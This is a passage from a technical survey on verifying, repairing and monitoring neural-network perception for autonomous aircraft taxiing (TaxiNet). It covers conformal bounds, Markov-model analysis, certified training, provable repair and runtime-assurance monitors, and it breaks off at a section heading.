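If $\hat{p}$ is the estimated offset and $p$ now stands for the true one, the coverage statement is

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{p} - p| \le q\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

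If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. If $q$ is 0.8 m, the network's error stays well within a budget of 2 m on at least 95% of images.

This 95% is an average over images. Coverage could be 99% for the nine-tenths of images taken near the centreline and 59% for the rest, where the error budget may be tightest. It is also an average over calibration sets. With 999 calibration images, an engineer can use the largest score as $q$ and claim 99.9% coverage, although the zero-failure rule requires 2,995 trials for the same rate. The conformal claim is weaker because the true miss rate is above 0.1% for 37% of randomly drawn calibration sets.

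The proof also assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. This assumption fails when the calibration images are neighbouring frames of one video, or when they were taken in summer and the system is used in winter. It can also fail when the controller changes. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) call this control-based shift in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. If a careful pilot steered while the camera collected the calibration images, nearly all of them show the runway from close to the centreline. An automatic controller that strays further from it encounters more of the difficult views, so the miss rate can exceed 5% even in the same weather with the same network. Runtime shields that use conformal ranges to block risky actions depend on the same assumption unless their designers correct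 for the shift.

### From a confusion matrix to the chance of leaving the taxiway

Engineers still have to work out what an error rate per image means for the aircraft's path. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for TaxiNet in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They used the version that sorts position into five ranges and heading into three, and replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often each mistake occurred on 11,108 test images. Such a table is called a confusion matrix. This is the one for heading, with percentages of each row:

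| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The percentages become part of a Markov model, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other one. Here a state is a combination of true position and heading, and leaving the taxiway is an extra state with no way back. In each step, the model draws an estimate from the row for the true state, the controller chooses a steering action for that estimate, and a simplified law of motion gives the next state. If $\alpha(\hat{s} \mid s)$ is the share of images from state $s$ that the network assigns to $\hat{s}$, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

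$$P(s, s') = \sum_{\hat{s}\,:\,F(s,\,g(\hat{s})) = s'} \alpha(\hat{s} \mid s)$$

where $g$ is the controller and $F$ the motion, as in the perception contracts. The sum covers every estimate that would lead the aircraft from $s$ to $s'$. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then computes the total probability of all paths that leave the taxiway within $N$ steps.

The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. The study gives its results only as plots, but calculating from the model code in its appendix puts the chance of leaving the taxiway at roughly 0.9% within 4 steps, 7% within 10 and 21% within 30. These rates would be unacceptable in service. Păsăreanu and colleagues explain that the system was at an early stage and that their industrial partner, which was retraining the network, cared more about trends than exact probabilities. They also consider a short horizon sufficient,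 because a separate planner sets waypoints and the controller only steers from one to the next.

### Uncertainty in the table

The percentages in the matrix come from a finite number of images, so the true rates may differ. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to compute a confidence interval for the final probability from the counts. FACT could not analyze more than four steps within two hours. At four steps, the plotted intervals for the probability of leaving the taxiway stay below 4% at confidence levels from 95% to 99%.

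These intervals omit mistakes that never occurred in the data. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced the estimate "right", so the model assigns this mistake zero probability. By the zero-failure rule, its rate could be as high as 0.14% even if all the images were independent. To be 95% sure that upper bounds on all nine entries in the matrix hold at once, an engineer needs about 99.4% confidence in each, which raises the constant in the rule from 3 to 5.2 and this bound to 0.25%. Scarbro and Mangal build their model with Clopper–Pearson intervals, which extend the zero-failure rule to any number of failures, and set the confidence of each interval high enough to support a joint claim about all of them.

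A more serious weakness is that the model treats errors at successive steps as independent. When the heading is straight, the network wrongly estimates "left" 30.4% of the time, so the probability of three such errors in a row is 2.8% under the model. If a shadow that stays in view for all three images causes the errors, the probability could be close to 30%. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe their result as an average-case analysis, not a worst-case one.

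### Separate models for bright and dark images

Engineers can identify the cause of some of these repeated mistakes. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. Heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight, the network classified 964 bright images correctly and reported a left heading for 44. For dark images, those counts were 499 and 621.

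The analysis uses a Markov model for each condition and joins stretches of 20 steps. An error means the aircraft is more than 8 m from the centreline or more than 35° off its direction. The aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting in the middle range of position and heading, and the analysis uses the worst case for the remaining 10%.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Error probability |
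|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled data | Pooled data | 30.7% |

The pooled model selects bright or dark conditions at random at every step instead of keeping them constant through the day. Its result is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

Engineers may not know in which order light and dark stretches will come. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a condition on the aircraft's likely states that restores itself: if it holds at the start of any stretch, bright or dark, an error occurs with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, and if none occurs, the condition holds again at the end. For $k$ stretches in any order, the error probability is then at most

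$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k$$

For bright stretches alone, the proof uses $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which gives a bound of 9.6% for ten stretches. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, it uses $\varepsilon = 0.306$, and the bound reaches 52% after two. The rule is sound, but it can't produce a useful guarantee when the network performs this badly in the dark.

Watson and colleagues advise treating the probabilities with caution because the models are so simplified. The middle position range extends 1.6 m to either side of the centreline, so the model cannot represent Boeing's 1.5 m requirement. It also assumes that error rates are the same everywhere within a range. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) deals with a similar problem by widening the interval for each range according to how steep a fitted curve of detection probability is there.

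### Generalisation bounds

All these methods need labelled images that the training algorithm has not used. A generalisation bound instead limits the failure rate on new images using the training images themselves. In its simplest form, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true failure rate} \;\le\; \text{training failure rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of independent training images and $|H|$ is the number of different networks that training could have produced. For a network chosen before anyone looked at the images, $|H|$ is 1, and the square root covers ordinary sampling error. But training selects the network that fits the images best, so the bound has to hold for every candidate at once, and $\ln|H|$ is the price.

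For the small TaxiNet network, with about 750 weights of 32 bits each, $|H|$ is $2^{24{,}000}$ and its logarithm is about 16,600. With 10,000 training images and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.91, so the bound guarantees only that a network with no training failures will fail on less than 91% of new images. For the version with two million weights, the square root is 47, which is uninformative because a failure rate cannot exceed 1. A separate test set of 10,000 images would give a margin of 0.012 for either network.

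More refined bounds replace the number of possible networks with other measures of complexity, such as the overall size (norm) of the weights. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) describes tests of several bounds, first on small examples and then on aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and ACAS Xu. The bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. According to the report, some norm-based measures also correlate negatively with generalisation, so a better score can go with worse performance on new data.

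The Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project recommends supplementing the bounds with statistical hypothesis tests, simulations of different scenarios and conformal prediction. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis wrote the project's report. It carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect EASA's views, but EASA expects the findings to support its rulemaking on AI.

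### When operating conditions change

Every figure so far applies only to images like the ones in the sample. If an airport resurfaces its runway or an airline starts flying in winter, the failure rate may change, and neither the existing test results nor more images from the old conditions will show the change.

Separate error estimates for each condition help when only the mix of conditions changes. Based on the accuracies Watson and colleagues report, the network gets the heading wrong on 8.75% of bright images and 46.13% of dark ones. If a tenth of operations take place in the dark, the overall error rate is 12.5%, and if half do, it is 27.4%. An engineer can recalculate the overall rate for a new mix without collecting more images. But each condition needs enough data of its own. To support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 in each of the eight bins of the TaxiNet trace table, the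 test would need 23,960 independent trials in total, all without a failure. The bin for low sun, rain and clear markings has 60 test images, which could support a bound no lower than 4.9%.

Estimating error rates separately for each true state also protects against control-based shift, because a new controller changes how often the aircraft visits a state but not how often the network errs there. It doesn't protect against what Scarbro and Mangal call deployment shift, which changes the error rates themselves. Their intervals allow for some change in these rates, but an interval's width depends on the number of images and how many of them were failures, not on how much conditions will differ next winter.

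Another answer is to limit the operational design domain. If the operator forbids taxiing in the dark, the relevant figure is 3.0% rather than 55.1%. Somebody then has to decide when it is too dark to taxi, and the limit covers only conditions that the engineers thought of.

Data from the new conditions can show whether the old model still applies. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* first builds a Markov model with an interval for every probability and computes the lowest chance, within those intervals, of meeting the requirement. It then uses data from the new environment to calculate how likely it is that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. For example, the result might be that the model applies with probability 0.9 and that, if it does, the vehicle meets its requirement with probability at least 0.95. Wider intervals raise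 the first probability and lower the second. The method reliably recognised changed environments in two simulated tasks, following waypoints and driving an underpowered car up a hill, both much simpler than a runway task.

Engineers can collect in-service data by running the network on aircraft without letting it steer, provided another instrument records the true position. The pilot's steering determines which views the camera gets, so the engineers still need separate rates for each state. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each making ten taxi runs a day, would collect data from 365,000 runs a year. If none failed and the runs were independent, one year of data would support a failure rate of no more than about 8 in a million per run. Supporting a rate of 1 in a billion would take more than 8,000 years, during which the network's weights could not change.

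## Training, repairing or constructing weights to satisfy a requirement

Tests and proofs evaluate a network's weights without changing them. If they show that the network exceeds its error budget, engineers have to change the weights, and they can use the requirement to guide the change. They can build the requirement into the loss before training, use it to correct a trained network, or replace part of the training with known geometry.

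### Certified training

Ordinary training lowers the error on the training images and ignores what happens between them. Certified training adds a penalty for errors that nearby images might cause. For an image $x$ with true state $s$, let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}$ be an upper bound on the loss over all images in which no pixel differs from $x$ by more than $r$. The training algorithm then minimises

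$$\kappa\,\mathcal{L}(f_w(x), s) + (1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}(x, s)$$

where $\kappa$, a number from 0 to 1, sets the balance. Training usually starts with $\kappa = 1$ and $r = 0$, so that the network learns the task first. The software then lowers $\kappa$ and increases $r$ step by step.

Suppose TaxiNet estimates an offset of 2.1 m for an image taken at an offset of 2 m, and the verifier bounds the estimate between 1.7 and 2.6 m under small brightness changes. The ordinary squared error is 0.01, but the worst-case squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the combined loss is 0.185. Nearly all of it comes from the worst case, so the algorithm mainly narrows the range between the bounds.

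The best current methods compute these bounds by interval propagation, even though it is one of the loosest techniques. If each pixel can change by at most $r$, the input to a first-layer unit can change by at most $r$ times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For example, a unit with weights 1 and −1 detects an edge by comparing two neighbouring pixels, and its input can change by up to $2r$ in either direction. The loss therefore discourages large weights and sharp responses, some of which the network needs for accuracy.

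Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned several methods automatically and checked the resulting classifiers with α,β-CROWN. These are some of their better results:

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Correct on original images | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 30% of full brightness | 98.8% | 93.4% |
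| Photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 0.8% | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| The same photographs | 3.1% | 55.3% | 34.5% |
| Photographs in 200 categories (Tiny ImageNet) | 0.4% | 39.8% | 30.7% |

Ordinary networks easily exceed 90% on CIFAR-10, so this training lowers accuracy considerably. Progress has also stalled for larger changes. In the table's third row, plain interval training from 2019 reaches 52.6% and 35.1%, about the same as the newer method. These figures are optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues chose training settings on the test images, as is customary in the field. When they chose them on separate images for CIFAR-10, the results were almost always worse.

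Some newer methods replace part of the bound with the loss on the worst image that a search can find. Their training loss is no longer a sound bound, so a verifier has to provide the guarantee after training. In practice, all certified training needs this verification, since the loss hardly ever reaches zero.

Certified training lets a reviewer link the error budget to the calculation that produced every weight. But the link is to the loss as a whole, so it doesn't explain why any weight has its particular value. The guarantee also covers only local robustness, meaning small pixel changes to known images.

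### Repair as a linear program

Repair starts from a trained network and a list of failures. Suppose the last layer of a network receives two hidden values and multiplies them by the weights 0.2 and 0.3 to estimate an offset in metres. For one image the hidden values are 1 and 2, so the estimate is

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 = 0.8$$

If the perception contract requires an estimate of at least 1 m for this image, the changes $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ to the two weights must satisfy

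$$\Delta_1 + 2\Delta_2 \ge 0.2$$

Raising the second weight by 0.1, to 0.4, is enough to satisfy the requirement. The first weight alone would have to rise by 0.2. The smallest total change is therefore $\Delta_2 = 0.1$, and the engineer can record the requirement as the reason for the change.

A second image, with hidden values 2 and 1, adds another condition. Its estimate is 0.7 m and must not exceed 0.75 m, but the first repair would raise it to 0.8 m. The new condition is $2\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 \le 0.05$. The smallest total change that satisfies both conditions lowers the first weight to about 0.167 and raises the second to about 0.417. The estimates are then exactly 1 m and 0.75 m.

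Finding the smallest change to a layer's weights that satisfies a list of linear conditions is a linear program, a standard problem that software can solve for many thousands of weights. If the conditions contradict each other, the solver proves that no repair of that layer exists.

A linear program can find the smallest repair to the last layer because the output depends linearly on that layer's weights. Changing an earlier layer can switch later units on or off, which makes the problem much harder. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) solves this by keeping two copies of the network. The original copy determines which units are on, and the second computes the output with the repaired weights. A change to one layer of the second copy then has a linear effect on the output, so a linear program can again find the smallest repair. However, the result is no longer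 an ordinary network, so the verifier and the software on the aircraft must both support the new design.

The method can also repair the network on infinitely many inputs at once. Because the original copy fixes where units switch on and off, the repaired network is linear between those boundaries, and the solver only needs to check the corners of each piece. In practice, the method can only repair lines and two-dimensional slices, because finding the pieces takes too long in higher dimensions. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* instead uses linear bounds, like those verifiers use, to find a small change to the weights that makes the output acceptable throughout a region.

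Rounding can undo a repair. If the chip stores weights between −2 and 2 as 8-bit integers with a step of 2/127, the repaired weights 0.2 and 0.4 become 0.2047 and 0.3937, and the estimate drops to 0.992 m, just below the 1 m limit. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that repair tools typically search over continuous values and round afterwards. An engineer should therefore build a margin into the solver's constraint, such as requiring 1.05 m, and check the repair again on the rounded weights.

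### How much a repair breaks

A small change to a weight can have a large effect on other images. Raising the second weight by 0.1 changes the estimate by a tenth of the second hidden value, which is 1 m if that value is 10 on another image. The linear program minimises the change in the weights, which only indirectly limits the change in behaviour.

Sotoudeh and Thakur measured the damage in three experiments and compared it with fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the failures. The harm is the loss of accuracy on inputs unlike the repaired ones:

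| Network | Repaired failures | Harm from provable repair | Harm from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph classifier | 100 to 752 difficult photographs | 1.1–5.3 points | 8.2–15.4 points |
| Digit classifier | 10 to 100 lines from a clear digit to a foggy one | 1.3–5.9 points | 3.2–56.0 points |
| ACAS Xu network | 10 two-dimensional slices | 0 of 5,466 inputs | 650 of 5,466 inputs |

The photograph results are for the layer whose repair did the least harm. That layer was chosen using the same images that supply the table's figures, so the results look somewhat better than they should. With the right settings, fine-tuning also did better than the table shows. For 100 foggy lines, the better of two settings lost 3.2 points on clear digits and gained 60 on new foggy ones, while repairing the last layer lost 5.9 and gained 46. But fine-tuning can't guarantee anything about the points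 along each line that it didn't sample.

The ACAS Xu experiment concerns the "weak left" property that Guy Katz and colleagues had refuted with Reluplex. The repair took 21 seconds and provably corrected all ten slices. It also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other known counterexamples. The property covers a five-dimensional region, and the repaired network still violates it at the remaining 290 points. A certificate of "provable repair" should therefore specify which inputs the proof covers.

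Later methods extend repair to other networks and try to limit its side effects. For ReLU networks, *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) adds a guarantee that the repair stays local. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Zhe and Thakur, 2024) corrects a network's outputs on listed images without changing its architecture. *RepTran* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested three variants of that method by Nawas, Zhe and Thakur. When those variants corrected more failures, they also broke more correct answers or took much longer, and one that uses linear programming ran out of time on five of nine benchmarks.

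Repair addresses the complaint about unexplained parameters for only a small part of a network. In the first example, the requirement accounts for the added 0.1 but not for the original 0.3 or the other weight. A reviewer gets a record of why the network changed, like the entry for a bug fix in handwritten software, but nobody can read the rest of the network as they could read the rest of a handwritten program.

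### Estimators built from known geometry

Some parameters of a vision system can come directly from measurements. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, estimate a camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation, relative to a flat object of known shape, such as a runway marking. They proceed as follows:

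1. They describe the marking as polygons. Their runway threshold markings consist of 19 polygons with 76 corners.
2. They derive a decoder, which turns a camera pose into a black-and-white image. It projects each corner onto the image using the focal length, then works out which pixels lie inside the polygons.
3. They train an encoder, an ordinary convolutional network, to recover the pose from the decoder's images.
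4. They run the encoder on images from a dense grid of poses and record its largest error.
5. They calculate how much larger the error could be between the grid points.

A reviewer can trace every constant in the decoder to a property of the camera or a measurement of the marking. But the decoder stays in the laboratory, and the vehicle carries the encoder, whose weights still come from training.

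The guarantee for the encoder is

$$\text{error} \le (\delta + \eta)(L_D L_E + 1) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error on the grid and $\eta$ is the grid step. $L_D$ limits how much the image changes when the camera moves, $L_E$ limits how much the estimate changes when the image does, and $\delta$ is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. For the runway markings, in millimetres, the bound is

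$$(0 + 50)(1 \times 0.3976 + 1) + 1{,}963 = 2{,}033$$

The model markings measured 0.3 by 0.1 m and were seen from 1.2 to 4 m away, so a position error of 2 m is very large. The bound on the rotation error is 31°. The median errors over 10,000 simulated images are much smaller, at 128 mm and 2.5°. Nearly all of the bound on position comes from the encoder's worst error on the grid, so a finer grid would hardly lower it.

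To keep $L_E$ small, Santa Cruz and colleagues limit every encoder weight to between −0.05 and 0.05. The reason for this limit is recorded and applies to every weight, but training still sets each value within the range. The limit may also contribute to the large errors.

For a marking of known shape, handwritten methods can also calculate the pose from the marking's corners. One of them had a median position error of 23 mm, but it found an acceptable pose in only 89% of the images, and its worst error among those was 1.4 m. The encoder gave a pose for every image, with a worst error of 1.6 m. Engineers could write low-level requirements for the handwritten method, so using a network here provides a pose for every image but loses traceability.

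The guarantee assumes that the camera is calibrated, that the whole marking is in view and that at most a given number of pixels are wrong. A hundred wrong pixels add only about 4 mm to the bound. The guarantee does not cover large obstructions, general changes in lighting, or other clutter unless a separate filter removes it. On a real runway, an earlier step would have to turn worn paint and glare into a clean black-and-white image, and would need separate evidence that it works.

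The bound is also conditional on two values that the paper does not establish. Santa Cruz and colleagues set $\delta$ to zero because no two poses on the grid produced the same image, but poses between grid points can differ by less than a pixel and look identical. They also set $L_D$ to 1 without deriving it. No finite value can hold for arbitrarily small movements, because a pixel flips from black to white all at once. The proof instead needs a limit on how many pixels can change within one grid step, which could be calculated from the geometry.

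### Evidence after a weight change

Any change to the weights creates a new network, even if it changes a single number. Some of the earlier evidence never depended on the weights and remains valid:

| Evidence | After a weight change |
|---|---|
| Labels, domain bins and sources of existing images | Keep; add records for any new images |
| Proof that the control law tolerates the error budget | Keep |
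| Image model | Keep if its training did not involve the controller; otherwise check again |
| Proofs about the network's output | Repeat, with help from the old proof |
| Closed-loop proof based on steering ranges | Recompute the ranges; keep the rest if they lie within the old ones |
| Test results and conformal error limits | Repeat on images that the repair did not use |
| Rules over internal activations | Extract again |
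| Comparison of trained and deployed versions | Repeat |

If developers repair a controller because it failed on a test image, that image has become training data. Passing on it afterwards doesn't show how the controller will perform on new images, so the developers need fresh test images for an unbiased result.

When a network is updated, a verifier can reuse work from the earlier proof. Branch and bound produces a tree of the splits that led to a proof, and *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) uses a modified version of this tree as the starting point for verifying the updated network. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also reuses the reasoning in each branch, but notes that many results no longer carry over after a large change. If only the last layer has changed, every bound on the earlier layers remains valid.

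Engineers can also plan for weight changes in advance. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes proofs that cover a range of values for each weight. In the repair example, a proof covering values of the second weight from 0.25 to 0.45 would show that the estimate for the first image never exceeds 1.1 m, and it would still hold after the repair to 0.4. Wider ranges permit larger repairs but loosen the bounds, so the original proof may fail.

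Old test results can sometimes support the new weights in a similar way. Suppose a proof shows that the second hidden value never exceeds 4 on any possible image. Raising its weight by 0.1 then moves the estimate by at most 0.4 m, so the new network is within 2 m on every image where the old one was within 1.6 m. If the old tests support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for the 1.6 m limit, they support the same rate for the new network at 2 m, and the developers do not have to restart the trial count. Without such a bound, they must repeat the tests in full. Meanwhile, aircraft already in service must either keep the old weights, with their known failure, or stop using the function.

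## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

A runtime monitor checks the network's inputs and outputs or the vehicle's state during operation, and triggers a fallback when a check fails. This gives an airline an alternative to removing a network with a known failure or using it unprotected. For a taxiing aircraft, the fallback may only centre the nose wheel and brake. Engineers can write low-level requirements for a program that compares a measured position with a limit and applies the brakes, whereas nobody can prove that TaxiNet handles every shadow correctly.

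### Simplex and ASTM F3269

The usual design is the Simplex architecture. As Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, it lets control switch from an unverified advanced controller to a backup controller in order to keep the vehicle safe. One cycle goes like this:

1. The network and its steering law propose a command.
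2. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the vehicle within its limit after that command.
3. If so, the command goes to the actuators. If not, the fallback controller takes over.
4. Once the vehicle is well inside its limit again, the monitor may return control to the network.

Aviation engineers call this pairing of a monitor with a fallback controller run-time assurance, and it works for any controller that is hard to verify, including a person. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops military aircraft from flying into the ground and contains no machine learning. Auto GCAS acts only after a pilot would have pulled up, so it rarely interferes with a mission.

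The same paper names F3269-21, from the standards organisation ASTM, and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance. The 2017 edition covers uncrewed aircraft with "complex functions". *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) counts learned components among these functions. It describes the goal as a standard good enough for the US Federal Aviation Administration to let developers change the complex function after certification without recertifying the aircraft. Under such a standard, developers could repair TaxiNet's weights without seeking a new approval each time.

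### The switching condition

The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller before the aircraft crosses its limit, early enough that the fallback can keep the aircraft within that limit whatever the network does in the meantime.

Let $B$ be the permitted distance from the centreline, $p$ the measured offset, $\varepsilon_m$ the largest error of that measurement, and $\theta$ the angle at which the aircraft points away from the line. The reaction time $\tau$ runs from the last successful check until the brakes act. During this time the network may still steer the wrong way, at up to the largest steering angle $\phi_{\max}$, which turns the aircraft by a further

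$$\Delta = \frac{v\tau}{L}\tan\phi_{\max}$$

The fallback then holds the heading and brakes with deceleration $a$. The network may stay in control as long as

$$|p| + \varepsilon_m + \left(v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}\right)\sin(\theta + \Delta) \;\le\; B$$

The first two terms give the aircraft's largest possible offset now, and the third gives how much further out it can roll before it stops. The third term applies the final heading to the whole distance, so it is slightly too large, which is safe.

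Suppose the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, the deceleration 2 m/s², the steering limit 10° and the measurement error at most 0.5 m. At TaxiNet's 5 m/s, the aircraft rolls 2.5 m before the brakes act and another 6.25 m while braking, and wrong steering can add 5° to its heading. The last two columns give the measured offset at which the monitor must switch:

| Speed | Heading away from the line | Sideways movement before stopping | Limit 10 m | Limit 1.5 m |
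|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0° | 0.77 m | 8.73 m | 0.23 m |
| 5 m/s | 5° | 1.53 m | 7.97 m | At any offset |
| 2 m/s | 0° | 0.07 m | 9.43 m | 0.93 m |
| 2 m/s | 5° | 0.24 m | 9.26 m | 0.76 m |

This monitor can easily keep the aircraft on the runway. But to enforce Boeing's 1.5 m requirement at 5 m/s, it would have to stop an aircraft that is parallel to the centreline and only 23 cm from it. Slowing to 2 m/s makes the requirement practical to enforce.

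### What a monitor can check

A monitor with an accurate, independent position measurement can apply this condition directly. Others look for signs that the network's estimate is wrong:

| Monitor | Input | Alarm when | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input novelty | The image | A property such as brightness is outside the range seen in training | The image looks ordinary, but the network gets it wrong |
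| Activation pattern | Values in an inner layer | They fall outside the ranges recorded in training | A wrong estimate produces familiar values |
| Predicted uncertainty | The network's own error estimate | It exceeds a limit | The network is confident and wrong |
| Consistency | The estimate and another sensor, or known geometry | They disagree by more than their expected errors | Both are wrong in the same way |
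| Vehicle-state limit | Measured position, heading and speed | The switching condition fails | The measurement drifts, or nobody set a limit for the hazard |

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) put three monitors in series around a network that finds the runway during landing. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the operational design domain, for example whether it is 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway along the approach and banked by at most 10°. The second measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and number of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all training images. The third checks values from the network's last layer before the output.

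The first monitor can check only what the aircraft can measure. Dario and colleagues' domain requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but their dataset doesn't record weather or light, so the monitor checks only position and attitude. Adding artificial fog to the test images did not change those measurements, so only the other two monitors could have detected it.

### Novelty and error

Novelty detectors are based on the assumption that a network works on images like its training data and fails on others. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption on small photographs and images of house numbers. They paired each of two network designs with 27 sets of unusual images, for a total of 54 scenarios. These images showed unknown objects, had changed brightness or blur, or contained small alterations designed to mislead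 the network.

They first simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every unusual image and accepts every ordinary one. Even for unknown objects, where the network cannot be right, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. It missed more in the other scenarios. It also rejected many correct answers. In one example, brightening the images reduced the network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so a monitor that rejects all images this bright discards four correct answers for every wrong one.

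Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. Their ranking depended on whether the test measured detection of unusual images or of the network's wrong answers. A monitor called Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of wrong answers but was not among the clear leaders at detecting unusual images. For each class, it records the smallest and largest value of each activation over the training images. These ranges form a box, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new image's activations fall outside it. In a separate test, a simple version caught 75% of errors on average, and 68% of its alarms were correct. Leaving out the training images that the network got wrong made the boxes tighter and raised the share of errors caught to 77%.

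An engineer choosing a monitor for TaxiNet should test whether it detects perception errors larger than the contract allows. Its accuracy at telling dusk from noon matters little if the network steers correctly at dusk.

### Predicted uncertainty and runway geometry

A network can also learn to predict how large its own error is likely to be. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained one to find the four corners of a runway and give a standard deviation for each coordinate. On 1,261 test images, the version they used for monitoring had a typical error of 0.8 pixels, and its predicted uncertainties matched the actual errors fairly well. All versions processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop.

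Valentin and colleagues warn that such a network can still be confident and badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions. They therefore added a consistency check adapted from GPS receivers, which use a similar test to detect a faulty satellite signal:

1. Calculate the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners.
2. Calculate where the corners of the real runway should appear from there.
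3. Divide each remaining difference by its predicted standard deviation, square it and add up the results, with a correction for the fit in step 1.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and orientation account for six numbers, so two are left over for the check. If the errors follow the predicted normal distributions, a good image exceeds a threshold $t$ with probability

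$$e^{-t/2}$$

A threshold of 13.8 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but this rate is sensitive to the predicted uncertainties. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing the standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use because the network is slightly overconfident. Without this correction, true errors 20% larger than predicted would increase the totals by a factor of 1.44 and raise the false-alarm rate to 0.8%.

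To test the check, they moved the predicted far end of the runway 184 m from its true position. The totals for these faults were clearly separate from those for normal images. This is encouraging, but a 184 m fault is large, and they report no rate of missed or false alarms. They also split their images at random into training and validation sets, so images of the same runway could appear in both. Dario and colleagues, who used the same collection, kept all images of a runway in one set because they are so similar. The predicted uncertainties may therefore be less accurate on a new runway.

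The check also can't detect errors that are consistent with one another. If the network marks the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, some aircraft position will fit all four, so the total stays small. Comparing that position with GPS could reveal the error.

### The taxiing demonstration

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), by Cofer and colleagues, presents a demonstration for a network that steers along a runway centreline by camera. Cofer's presentation describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's offset without the network:

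- The GPS monitor adds up the measured velocity over time. The system prefers it when available.
- The vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate, and also corrects the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate, and serves when the other two are unavailable.

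A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A second program compares the current position and the predicted stopping point with limits, then commands normal speed, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. Cofer's team generated the selector and this second program from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct.

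To provoke failures, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The presentation gives no counts of missed or false alarms, so it shows that the architecture can work but not how reliably. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also cites a later flight test in which Cofer and colleagues tested a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance.

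### A shield that removes unsafe actions

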